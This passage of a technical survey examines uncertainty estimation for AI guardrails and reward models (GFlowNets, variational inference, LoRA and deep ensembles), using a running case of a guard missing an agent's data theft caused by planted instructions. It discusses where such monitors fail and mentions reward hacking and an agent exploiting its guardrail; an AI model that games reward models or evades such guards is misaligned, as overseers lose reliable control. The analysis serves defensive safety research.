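$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = e^{|y|\,(\beta \hat r - \log Z)}$$

where $\pi$ is the trained model and $\hat r$ is the reward after rescaling within a group of eight answers. The length now multiplies the exponent. If the term in parentheses is 0.01, training raises the probability of a 1,000-word-piece answer by a factor of about 22,000, and that of a 2,000-piece answer by that factor squared. The rescaled reward also depends on the other seven answers in the group, so the same answer has a different target each time. None of this has to hurt accuracy, but the frequencies no longer match the score in the first formula.

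Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, cast more doubt on whether FlowRL matches its target at all. When they replaced its learned normalizer with random noise, average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks rose from 35.6 to 36.2 percent. If the normalizer worked as the theory describes, noise should have ruined the training. They also tested both versions on an artificial target with three separate modes in 100 dimensions. After 500 steps, about the length of a typical post-training run, both produced nearly uniform samples that did not show the modes. In a published log of a FlowRL run, 55 of 421 training steps had exploding gradients.

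Their remedy is to estimate the normalizer from the answers sampled for each question, which removes the extra network. Bartoldson and colleagues had already used a similar estimate. With this change and some safeguards against extreme updates, accuracy rose to 40.9 percent, and training stayed stable on a model with 235 billion parameters. This settles much of the doubt about whether GFlowNet-style training can work on large models, but it doesn't solve the problem of the missing theft explanation. If every sampled explanation is a backup or a test, the estimates are $0.90/0.918$ and $0.08/0.082$, both about 0.98, so all the samples give the same wrong normalizer. Liu and colleagues state that their theorem describes the distribution at zero loss and does not guarantee that training reaches zero loss.

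The test of $\beta$ shows that accuracy is a poor guide to the distribution. The basic target favors a correct answer over an equally probable wrong one by a factor of about 3 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 3 million when $\beta$ is 15. Average accuracy was 37.9 percent with $\beta$ at 1 and 36.4 percent with $\beta$ at 15.

Diversity is a poor substitute too. An AI judge rated the diversity of GFlowRL's solutions 3.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6 for FlowRL's and 1.2 for GRPO's. A more diverse sampler is less likely to have collapsed onto one explanation, but the rating doesn't show how diverse the samples should be. If a guardrail assigned a probability of one third each to backup, test and theft, its samples would be far more diverse than those from the correct posterior, and it would put the risk of the database copy at 0.34, ten times too high.

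Bartoldson and colleagues mainly wanted to speed up training. Their system lets several machines generate answers while another trains the model, and on grade-school mathematics it trained a model nearly 50 times faster than the one earlier method with comparable accuracy. The effect on diversity was mixed. In a test where small models searched for prompts that provoke toxic replies, the average distance between prompts was 0.65 for a slower GFlowNet and 0.42 to 0.49 for the faster system. With larger models, the faster system's prompts were slightly more varied, at 0.35 to 0.37 compared with 0.32.

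Cho and colleagues added a memory of earlier prompts to guide the search, partly because they expected a GFlowNet to concentrate on a fairly narrow region at any one time. In their ablation on ten text tasks, off-policy training raised accuracy from 74.4 to 75.2 percent without the memory and to 80.2 percent with it. For a guardrail, this suggests that keeping varied past explanations may be as important as the loss.

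The main experiments in these four papers measure accuracy, reward, speed and diversity. Except on the artificial target with three modes, they do not compare how often a model samples an output with how often it should, or test whether disagreement among samples predicts mistakes. An operator who wants to use such samples as a posterior over explanations would have to run those tests.

### Doubt about the score and about the predictor

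A single GFlowNet is trained on a fixed score, so it can't represent uncertainty about the score itself. In *Interpretable epistemic uncertainty decomposition in sequential generative models via polynomial chaos surrogates*, Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Ubaru and colleagues (2025) therefore train several GFlowNets, each with a different plausible version of the score, and fit a polynomial that predicts how the policy would change under versions they have not tried. The fitted polynomial can produce 10,000 hypothetical policies in a fraction of a second.

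In one experiment, GFlowNets chose the conditions for a chemical reaction in four steps, and the score came from models each trained on only 30 percent of the available measurements. The polynomial was fitted to 50 GFlowNets and tested on 100 others. Its 95 percent intervals covered the new policies 97 to 100 percent of the time for the catalyst, the base and the halide, but only 77 percent for the additive. The intervals were therefore too narrow for the most uncertain choice, since the additive varied most from one score to another.

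In a small language-like task, which is closer to what a guardrail does, GFlowNets generated arithmetic expressions from a vocabulary of 17 symbols. Reward models, each trained on 20 labeled examples, scored the expressions. The 95 percent intervals covered new policies only 68 percent of the time. Neither test compares the intervals with the correct answer, so even full coverage would have shown only that the polynomial predicts what other GFlowNets do.

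The method can also show uncertainty that a single sampler of causal graphs would miss. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues applied it to measurements of 11 proteins and related molecules in human cells. For each GFlowNet, they scored the graphs using a different random 200 of the 853 observations. All 12 arrows they examined varied widely between GFlowNets. Each GFlowNet used less than a quarter of the data, so this variation probably overstates the uncertainty that would remain with all 853 observations. It still shows how much one GFlowNet's posterior can depend on which observations are used to score the graphs.

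GFlowNets can also sample predictors instead of explanations. *GFlowOut* (Dianbo Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this by building on dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. If dropout stays on at prediction time, each pattern of disabled units, or *mask*, can give a different answer, and the spread of the answers indicates uncertainty about the predictor. Ordinary dropout switches off each unit independently. GFlowOut instead trains a GFlowNet to choose the mask layer by layer, so each choice can depend on earlier ones and on the input. It scores each mask by its prior probability times the probability that the masked network gives to the correct label.

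This method addresses uncertainty about $\theta$, the predictor's weights, but not about $z$, the explanation. It takes less compute than training several full networks, but all the masked networks share one set of weights. If those weights contain nothing about planted instructions, switching some of them off will not produce a predictor that recognizes the theft.

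## Amortized variational inference and what its objective leaves out

Like GFlowNets, *amortized variational inference* trains a network to learn a posterior from a score, the prior times the likelihood. It is the older method. Developers also apply it to a predictor's weights, including LoRA weights, but in this section the unknown is again the explanation $z$.

### A bound that a program can compute

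Let $x$ be the guardrail's logs, $p(x,z)$ the score of explanation $z$, and $q(z \mid x)$ the approximation to the posterior. By Bayes' rule, $p(x) = p(x,z)/p(z \mid x)$ for every $z$. Taking logarithms, adding and subtracting $\log q(z \mid x)$, and averaging over explanations drawn from $q$ gives

$$\log p(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{p(x,z)}{q(z \mid x)}\right]}_{\text{evidence lower bound}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big)$$

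The KL divergence is never negative, so the first term is at most $\log p(x)$, which is why it is called the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO. A program can estimate the ELBO by drawing explanations from $q$ and scoring them. The left side doesn't depend on $q$, so any change to $q$ that raises the ELBO lowers the KL divergence by the same amount, even though nobody can compute the divergence. In the database case the scores add up to 1, so $\log p(x)$ is 0 and the exact posterior has an ELBO of 0.

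Early variational methods fitted a separate $q$ to each case. Amortized methods train one network, the *encoder*, which takes $x$ as input and outputs $q$. Training maximizes the average ELBO over many cases.

### Three sources of error

The encoder's output can differ from the posterior because the family of distributions it can produce is too simple. For example, a single Gaussian has one peak, so it cannot represent two separate modes. Because the same encoder serves many cases, it may also produce a poor member of the family for a particular case. Finally, training may stop too early or get stuck.

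Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured the first two errors in networks that encode images as a few hidden numbers and then reconstruct them. For each image, they estimated $\log p(x)$ with a slow sampling method and fitted the best member of the family to that image alone. The *approximation gap* is $\log p(x)$ minus this best member's ELBO. The *amortization gap* is the further drop in ELBO from using the encoder's output instead. The table gives both in nats, for a simple Gaussian family and a more flexible one.

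| Images | Approximation gap, Gaussian | Amortization gap, Gaussian | Approximation gap, flexible | Amortization gap, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| Simplified photographs (CIFAR-10) | 14.75 | 37.47 | 1.60 | 42.12 |

On clothing and photographs, amortization caused more of the error than the Gaussian family did. The flexible family reduced the approximation gap but not the amortization gap. With the Gaussian family, a larger encoder lowered the amortization gap on clothing from 4.22 to 3.09 nats. These measurements include some of the third error, because poor encoder training widens the amortization gap just as limited capacity does. They also come from training images, so they leave out any extra loss on new cases, which matter most for a guardrail.

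### The price of dropping theft

Maximizing the ELBO minimizes the *reverse* KL divergence, which averages over the approximation. The *forward* KL divergence averages over the posterior:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_z q(z)\ln\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_z p(z)\ln\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}$$

Suppose $q$ drops the theft explanation and divides its 2 percent between the other two in proportion to their probabilities. The ratio $q/p$ is then $1/0.98$ for both, so the reverse KL is $\ln(1/0.98)$, or about 0.020 nats. The forward KL is infinite, because its theft term divides 0.02 by zero. The next table compares this error with two others.

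| Approximation | Probability of theft | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Average harm probability | Decision at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.032 | Block |
| Theft dropped | 0 | 0.020 | Infinite | 0.013 | Allow |
| Theft almost dropped | 0.000001 | 0.020 | 0.178 | 0.013 | Allow |
| Theft overestimated | 0.054 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.064 | Block |

Reverse KL gives the same penalty for dropping theft as for raising its probability to 0.054. These errors are very different for the operator, because the first lets the copy through and the second still leads to the right decision. Forward KL correctly penalizes dropping theft more, and the penalty is infinite if theft gets a probability of exactly zero. But a real network rarely outputs an exact zero, and at one in a million the penalty is only 0.178 nats. Neither divergence includes the harm probabilities, so neither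 can reflect that the 2 percent probability of theft accounts for more than half of the risk.

A small divergence does limit the error in the average, because by Pinsker's inequality the harm probabilities under $q$ and $p$ differ by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. At 0.020 nats this bound is 0.10, five times the operator's break-even point. The inequality guarantees an error of at most 0.005 only if the divergence is at most 0.00005 nats. Dropping half of the posterior adds only 0.69 nats to the divergence, a quarter of the total gap that Cremer and colleagues measured on handwritten digits with the Gaussian family.

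Reverse KL is also slow to correct the omission. Suppose an encoder gives theft a probability of one in a million. The gradient that would raise theft's *logit*, the number that the network converts into a probability, is about 0.00001 under reverse KL and 0.02 under forward KL. With plain gradient descent and a step size of 1, reverse KL would need roughly 100,000 steps to restore theft's probability, even if every gradient were exact. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes narrowing the amortization gap by starting from the encoder's output and refining it separately for each case. This refinement can improve the balance between backup and test, but if it also maximizes the ELBO, it will restore theft's probability very slowly.

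### Learning from simulated thefts

Minimizing forward KL seems to require samples from the posterior, which are what the guardrail lacks. A simulator avoids this problem. It draws an explanation $z$ from the prior, generates logs $x$ that such an explanation would produce, and gives the pair to the network as a training example. Averaged over all simulated logs, the forward KL is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(z \mid x)\,\|\,q(z \mid x))\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{p(z,x)}\big[\log q(z \mid x)\big] + \text{constant}$$

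The constant doesn't depend on $q$, so ordinary supervised training on the pairs minimizes forward KL. This method is *neural posterior estimation*, which *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes as learning a conditional density estimator for the posterior. In 10,000 simulated cases with logs like those of the database copy, about 200 would be thefts. A network that gives theft a probability of one in a million has a loss of 13.8 nats on each theft, so the omission shows in the training curve. If thefts are rare overall, the developer can simulate more of them and reduce their weight in the loss to compensate.

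*Wake-sleep*, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced in 1995, trains the simulator, a generative model, along with the encoder. In the sleep phase, the current simulator generates pairs of explanations and data, and the encoder learns from them, as in neural posterior estimation. In the wake phase, the encoder infers explanations for real data, and the simulator learns from those. Alternating these phases can reinforce an omission. If the encoder explains every real theft as a backup, the wake phase lowers the simulator's prior for theft, and the next sleep phase produces fewer thefts for the encoder to learn from.

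In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) trained language models with a method close to neural posterior estimation. They had a language model write short scenarios about sports, healthcare and general topics, and translate each into a probabilistic program. They ran the programs to compute posteriors, then fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to give the same probabilities for possible answers. Training on the full posterior minimizes forward KL over answers. However, the fine-tuned model returns a distribution over answers without the explanations, which remain in the program, so a guardrail trained this way would have none to show an auditor.

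Zhang and colleagues did measure calibration. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fine-tuning on full posteriors lowered the ECE of Llama 3 8B from 0.281 to 0.112. Temperature scaling, which adjusts confidence with one fitted number, reached 0.100 without fine-tuning, and the two together reached 0.069. Fine-tuning only on the mean of each posterior left the ECE at 0.216, which suggests that the spread of the targets mattered. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, temperature scaling alone gave a lower ECE (0.023) than the combination (0.032). The researchers also tried training on single simulated outcomes, which take much less computation to produce than full posteriors. This gave lower accuracy, and worse calibration after temperature scaling.

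### When the simulator differs from reality

All these methods learn the posterior of the simulated world. If every simulated thief works at night, the network learns that a copy made at noon is not theft. Exact inference in the same model would make the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues accept a version of this limitation, since their training targets are only as good as how well each generated program matches its scenario.

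Amortization adds a second kind of failure. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes software for amortized Bayesian inference, explains that a conventional sampler that has converged returns the posterior that Bayes' rule implies for the assumed model, even if that model is wrong. An amortized network may not return that posterior when real data differ from the simulations it was trained on. Its output then reflects the training distribution and the network's own tendencies, and may not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update. For example, if the company adopts a new log format that the simulator never produced, the guardrail might give theft almost any probability. Coverage tests on simulated cases can expose overconfidence on those cases, but they cannot detect this failure.

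One remedy uses real data whose explanations are unknown. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore, 2025) trains an approximate posterior together with a model of how real observations differ from simulated ones. The method outperformed earlier ones on several measures across benchmarks with deliberately wrong simulators. Companies have plenty of unlabeled logs, so a guardrail could use this approach. But nearly all those logs would come from harmless actions, and the error model might treat the traces of a real attack as another difference between simulation and reality.

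A second remedy applies when a program can compute the likelihood. By Bayes' rule, the ratio $p(x,z)/p(z \mid x)$ is the same for every $z$. *Self-consistency* training therefore penalizes a network when $p(x,z)/q(z \mid x)$ varies between explanations of a real case. Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency*, found that this made model comparison more robust, even when the models were badly wrong. In two synthetic and two real case studies, estimating each model's parameters and deriving the model's probability from them also worked better than having a network output the probability directly. For a guardrail, this favors working out the details of each candidate explanation over using a classifier that immediately outputs "backup", "test" or "theft".

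Self-consistency does not guarantee that theft is among the candidates. If the network only compares explanations it samples itself, and it never samples theft, the ratios for backup and test can agree, making the penalty zero. Trajectory balance, a closely related method, has the same problem when trained on the network's own samples.

### How GFlowNets relate to variational inference

The comparison is simplest for text written from left to right, which, as *$f$-Trajectory Balance* (2026) notes, needs no learned backward policy. If a GFlowNet for such text, with normalizer $Z$ and score $R(z)$, trains on its own samples, the expected gradient of the trajectory balance loss is

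$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[2\log\frac{Z\,q(z)}{R(z)}\,\nabla \log q(z)\right] = 2\,\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{q(z)}{R(z)}\,\nabla \log q(z)\right] = 2\,\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The normalizer drops out because $\nabla \log q(z)$ averages to zero under $q$. The expected training gradient therefore equals the reverse KL gradient up to a factor of two. *GFlowNets and variational inference* (2022) proves this for general GFlowNets, where the KL compares distributions over whole construction paths. *A Variational Perspective on Generative Flow Networks* (2022) developed the connection at the same time and explored mixtures of forward and reverse KL. A GFlowNet that trains only on its own samples therefore has no more protection against missing theft than reverse KL does.

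However, *Trajectory balance* shows that its loss has a less noisy gradient than plain reverse KL near the optimum. At the optimum, the logarithm on the left is zero for every sample, whereas the reverse KL estimate still varies from sample to sample. The learned normalizer works like a *baseline*, a running average that reinforcement learning methods subtract from their signal to reduce noise. Reverse KL training with such a baseline is almost the same algorithm as trajectory balance.

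The methods differ more when training uses paths from another source. Variational methods correct for the source by weighting each sample by $q$ divided by the probability of drawing it. Suppose half the training paths show theft, while $q$ gives theft a probability of one in a million. Each theft path then gets a weight of 0.000002, which restores the weak reverse KL gradient of 0.00001. The weights also make the gradient noisy when they vary widely between samples. Trajectory balance works without these weights. Its gradient on theft's logit is about 9.9, a million times stronger, and its loss is still zero only when theft has the right probability.

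Whitammer and colleagues tested these differences on causal graphs small enough to compute the posterior exactly. They generated 100 observations from a random graph, choosing that number so that the posterior would have many modes. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the sampler's distribution and the exact posterior. This measure is symmetric and equals zero when the two distributions match perfectly.

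| Training method | 3 variables | 4 variables | 5 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance, exploratory paths | 0.0000004 | 0.000009 | 0.0005 |
| Trajectory balance, own samples | 0.022 | 0.123 | 0.277 |
| Reverse KL, own samples | 0.022 | 0.125 | 0.306 |
| Reverse KL, exploratory paths with weights | 0.014 | 0.605 | 0.656 |

The two methods trained on their own samples performed almost identically, as the theory predicts. Exploration made trajectory balance more than 500 times as accurate on five variables but made reverse KL worse. The researchers attribute the worse result to noisy weights. On a molecule-design task, where they could only check how well sampling probabilities tracked scores, trajectory balance with exploration again did best.

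A third test had four modes near the corners of a 128 by 128 grid. Forward KL and wake-sleep found all four sooner than the other methods but reproduced them inaccurately. Trajectory balance also found all four and reproduced them well. These experiments are good evidence for preferring trajectory balance over reverse KL when exploration can reach the modes. They are weaker evidence for preferring it in guardrails, because exploration is much harder among written explanations. Hu and colleagues listed exploration as an open problem for their reasoning-chain sampler.

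A recent theorem gives the role of the training paths a precise form. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, bound the sum of the forward and reverse KL between a GFlowNet's output and its target. For trajectory balance, the bound is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \;\le\; c\,\sqrt{2\,\kappa\,L}$$

Here $L$ is half the average trajectory balance loss on the training paths, and $c$ is the total absolute difference between the sampler's path probabilities and the correct ones. The coverage factor $\kappa$ is large when training rarely visits the paths where these probabilities differ. If the sampler gives theft a probability of one in a million, $c$ is 0.04 and the true sum is about 0.20.

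| Training paths | $L$ | $\kappa$ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sampler's own | 0.00005 | 500,000 | 0.28 |
| Half of them theft | 25 | 1 | 0.28 |

Both rows give the same correct bound, but a developer can see the problem only in the second row, where the loss is large. In the first row, the loss is very small and $\kappa$ is large, but nobody can calculate $\kappa$ without knowing the correct probabilities. If training never visits theft, $\kappa$ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

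### Variational training of reasoning chains

Several recent methods apply the ELBO to language models, with the question as $x$, the chain of reasoning as $z$ and the answer as $y$. The encoder takes the question and the correct answer as input and generates chains that connect them. The reasoning model, which won't have the answer at test time, learns from those chains.

In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) first trained the encoder with reverse KL. They found that the encoder had trouble using the answer without shortcuts, such as copying it into the chain. They switched to forward KL, estimating it from chains that the reasoning model writes without being given the answer, each weighted by how often it leads to a correct answer. With the full method, a 4-billion-parameter model's average on mathematics benchmarks rose from 21.4 to 55.7 percent,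 compared with 51.4 for ordinary fine-tuning on the same dataset. When the encoder was not given the answer, the average was 48.2. The lead over ordinary fine-tuning was smaller on a 32-billion-parameter model, 72.0 to 70.3.

Forward KL protects against missed modes only if its samples include them. The samples here come from the reasoning model, so if it never writes the theft explanation, reweighting the samples can't add it. Zhou and colleagues also show that two standard methods, fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers and reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, implicitly weight each question by the model's current accuracy on it. A question the model gets right 1 percent of the time receives one ninetieth of the weight of a question it gets right 90 percent of the time. A guardrail trained this way would learn least from the attacks it most often misses.

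*Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related weakness. A reverse KL penalty keeps the answer-guided chains away from ones the model would rarely write on its own, but it does not make them cover all the chains it is likely to write. The method therefore trains on a random mixture, with half the chains written from the question alone and half with the answer as a guide. A 7-billion-parameter model's average on nine benchmarks rose from 37.8 to 50.2 percent, compared with 47.9 percent for the best competing method.

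*RationalRewards* (2026) is closer to a guardrail, because it trains a model to judge generated images and give reasons. A teacher model sees which image people preferred and writes a rationale, and a student then learns to write rationales without seeing the preference. The theory treats the teacher's rationales as samples from an approximate posterior. In practice the teacher is prompted to write them, which does not ensure that each rationale's frequency matches its probability of being true. If a guardrail's teacher saw the label "safe", it might write a fluent defense of the database copy regardless of the real reason for the label.

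The main results of Zhou and Wen and their colleagues concern accuracy, which does not show whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) measured calibration in models that answer questions about images, with and without ordinary chains of reasoning. In most settings, reasoning worsened the calibration of the probability that a model gives its chosen answer, in one case raising the ECE from 0.047 to 0.200. But in all sixteen comparisons, reasoning improved the calibration of agreement between repeated samples. For a guardrail that reasons before it scores an action, agreement between sampled chains may therefore be a better measure of confidence than the probability it gives a single verdict, provided the chains include the explanation that matters.

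## Deep ensembles of guardrail models and reward models

Unlike chains of reasoning sampled from one set of weights, a deep ensemble can show whether an equally good training run would have given a different harm score. It needs no new architecture or loss function.

### Five guards and their average

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out the usual recipe. The developer trains $M$ networks on the same data, each from different random starting weights and with the data in a different order. The loss should be one that a network minimizes by reporting true probabilities, as ordinary cross-entropy is. If $p_m(x)$ is the prediction of network $m$ for case $x$, the ensemble's prediction and disagreement are

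$$\bar p(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(x), \qquad I(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_m(x)\,\|\,\bar p(x)\big)$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information from the entropy formula, with equal weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommended five networks.

Suppose five copies of a guard score the database copy at 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.10. The average is 0.032 and the disagreement is 0.022 bits. A guardrail could block when the average is high and refer cases with high disagreement to a person.

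Equal weights make small minorities hard to represent. If 2 percent of training runs would produce a guard that recognizes planted instructions, an ensemble of five includes such a guard only about 10 percent of the time. When it does, that guard gets a fifth of the weight. If it scores the copy at 0.95 and the others score it at 0.013, the average is 0.20 instead of 0.013.

The members differ because training can end at many settings of the weights $\theta$. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) found that random starts tend to reach different modes of the posterior over $\theta$, while popular variational methods tend to stay in one. Because these modes are over weights, reaching several of them does not mean that any member accounts for the theft explanation. Giving each network a different random resample of the data would add variety, but each would then train on only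 about 63 percent of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made performance worse.

### Early results on images

On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the error rate in the 2016 experiments fell from 22.2 percent for one network to 19.1 percent for five and 18.7 percent for ten. Ensembles trained on handwritten digits became less certain when the researchers showed them letters, but the members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. The members of a guardrail ensemble could similarly agree that a theft is a backup if its logs look like a backup's.

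*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested ensembles of ten networks and other methods on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion at five intensities. All methods had similarly low calibration error under mild distortion, and ensembles had the lowest under strong distortion. Temperature scaling, fitted to undistorted images, became much worse as distortion grew. Ensembles of five networks gave most of the benefit of ensembles of 50. On shifted handwritten digits, variational inference over the weights did better than ensembles, and most methods made confident, wrong predictions about images that weren't digits.

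### Cheaper ensembles

Five networks need five times the training compute and memory of one. Operators often cannot keep five large language models in memory, so Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, train several LoRA adapters on one frozen model. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) uses a typical set-up of five rank-8 adapters trained for one pass over the data. In a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, each such adapter has about 4 million weights, so five increase the parameter count by roughly 0.3 percent.

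Other designs share more of the model between members. Several small output networks, or *heads*, can take the same internal features as input. An *epinet* is a small network attached to a large one. It takes the large network's features and a random index as input, and changing the index changes the prediction. The table compares the resources needed for $M$ members.

| Version | What the members share | Training | Each decision |
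|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pretraining | Data and architecture | $M$ pretraining and fine-tuning runs | $M$ full models, $M$ passes |
| Separate fine-tuning | Pretrained starting weights | $M$ fine-tuning runs | $M$ full models, $M$ passes |
| LoRA ensemble | A frozen pretrained model | $M$ adapters | One model in memory, $M$ passes |
| Several heads | Everything up to the last layers | One run can train all heads | One pass |
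| Epinet | A base network | One small extra network | One pass, plus cheap epinet samples |

LoRA saves memory but not all of the computation, because each adapter changes the model's internal activations. A guard with five adapters still has to process the logs five times.

According to *Epistemic Neural Networks*, an epinet gave better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 image classifiers, with fewer parameters than two of them. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) reports that the advantage also held on shifted images. These results are encouraging because joint predictions separate the database copy from the refunds. However, an epinet that relies on the base network's features can't restore information those features have lost, and neither can several heads.

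Heads that start from different random weights may also become similar during training. The method in *RewardUQ* (2026) penalizes each head for moving far from its starting weights, which keeps the heads diverse. Heads take little compute and can still be useful. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three heads on one reward model performed about as well as three full reward models, after one training epoch instead of three. However, *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than linear heads.

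Good calibration is weak evidence that disagreement among a LoRA ensemble's members is informative. In most of the experiments in *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024), a single network with LoRA was better calibrated than an ensemble of 16 networks with all their weights trained. A single network has no ensemble disagreement, so the benefit came from training fewer weights.

### How much disagreement survives shared training

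Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured what an ensemble loses when its members share part of their training. They split the average member's loss as follows:

$$\bar L - E = \underbrace{(\bar L - L_{\text{ens}})}_{\text{spread}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{ens}} - E)}_{\text{invisible to the ensemble}}$$

Here $\bar L$ is the members' average loss, $L_{\text{ens}}$ is the loss of their pooled prediction, and $E$ is the loss that even perfect predictions would have. The spread is zero when the members agree. The invisible part includes every error they share.

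The researchers trained small models that predict text character by character, branching each pair from a common parent after a share $b/T$ of the training. Compared with fully independent runs, the branches lost a fraction of the spread that followed

$$\text{fraction lost} \approx 0.857\,(b/T)^{0.445}$$

Branching halfway through training loses about 63 percent of the spread, and branching with a tenth of the run remaining loses about 82 percent. At $b/T = 0.625$, the formula predicts that about 30 percent remains. LoRA pairs that started from that point had a quarter to half the spread of fully trained branches, or roughly 8 to 15 percent of the spread between independent models. A higher LoRA rank helped, but even adapters with a rank of half the model's width kept less than half the spread of full branches.

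These figures come from small models that predict text, so they may not apply to models that predict harm labels. Studies that report good diversity in LoRA ensembles usually compare them with other fine-tuned copies of one model, whereas Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compare them with models trained separately from the start. If a guardrail developer builds an ensemble by fine-tuning an existing language model, its members share nearly all of their training.

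Rewarding the members for disagreeing does not solve this. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added a diversity penalty, the spread rose at every model size, but the individual members got worse, which largely cancelled the gain.

Disagreement can still be informative when ensemble members share features. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) studied an ensemble that predicts the physical results of actions from shared, frozen features. For predictions one step ahead in familiar situations, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the actual error. After 15 imagined steps, the correlation was 0.22. If an ensemble guard forecasts the effects of an agent's plan, its disagreement might therefore be least informative about the harms that take longest to appear.

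### Reward models under pressure

*Reward models* provide a better test of disagreement as a safety signal. They score a language model's answers by how much people would prefer them. Developers train the language model to raise this score, and it may learn to exploit errors in the reward model, called *reward hacking*. An agent could exploit its guardrail in the same way.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models from different fine-tuning seeds and compared three ways to combine their scores $R_i$:

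$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{penalized}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i(R_i)$$

A much larger reward model stood in for human judgment and supplied the training labels. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They then picked the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt. With 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles improved the final quality by about 30 percent without label noise and 75 percent with it. The worst-case and penalized scores prevented overoptimization in both settings, but the mean score did not prevent it when the labels were noisy.

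Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The two cautious scores had to be combined with a small penalty (weight 0.01) for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

For a guardrail, the worst case is the highest harm score. If the five guards' scores for the database copy were half as high, their average would be 0.016 and the highest would be 0.05. With a threshold of 0.02, using the average would allow the copy, while using the highest score would block it. Adding half the variance to the average would barely change it, because the variance of such small probabilities is only about 0.0003. Adding one standard deviation would raise it to 0.033, above the threshold. A developer therefore can't simply copy the variance penalty from reward models, whose scores have a much wider range.

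Each reward model can also add an arbitrary constant to its scores for each prompt, because training on comparisons fixes only the difference between two answers' scores. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reports a median variance above 3.81 among ten reward models scoring the same answer, but some of that may come from these constants. A guard trained on "harmful" and "safe" labels can't add such constants to its harm probabilities.

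### Errors that every member shares

Averaging removes only the errors that differ between members. Suppose the members' errors average zero across cases, have standard deviation $\sigma$, and have correlation $\rho$ between any two members. If $p$ is the true probability and $s^2$ the sample variance of the members' scores, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar p - p)^2\big] = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}[s^2] = \sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

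With five members, $\sigma = 0.02$ and $\rho = 0.8$, the scores differ by about 0.009, while the average is typically wrong by 0.018. Someone who assumed the members were independent would expect an error of only 0.004. Adding more members would barely reduce the actual error.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) measured how much of this correlation comes from pretraining. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one into five reward models per task. The 25 reward models for each task and size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but they differed much more when choosing the best of 64 summaries. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, two reward models chose the same summary 43 percent of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 26 percent of the time if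 they didn't.

A reward model gave the summaries it chose an average score of 2.88. Reward models with the same pretraining gave them 2.63, and those with different pretraining gave them 2.35, so scoring with the same-pretraining models revealed less than half of the overestimate that scoring with the others did. According to a larger reward model, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the original language model's 85.3 percent of the time. This rose to 87.3 percent with an ensemble of five fine-tuning seeds and 90.0 percent with an ensemble of five pretraining seeds.

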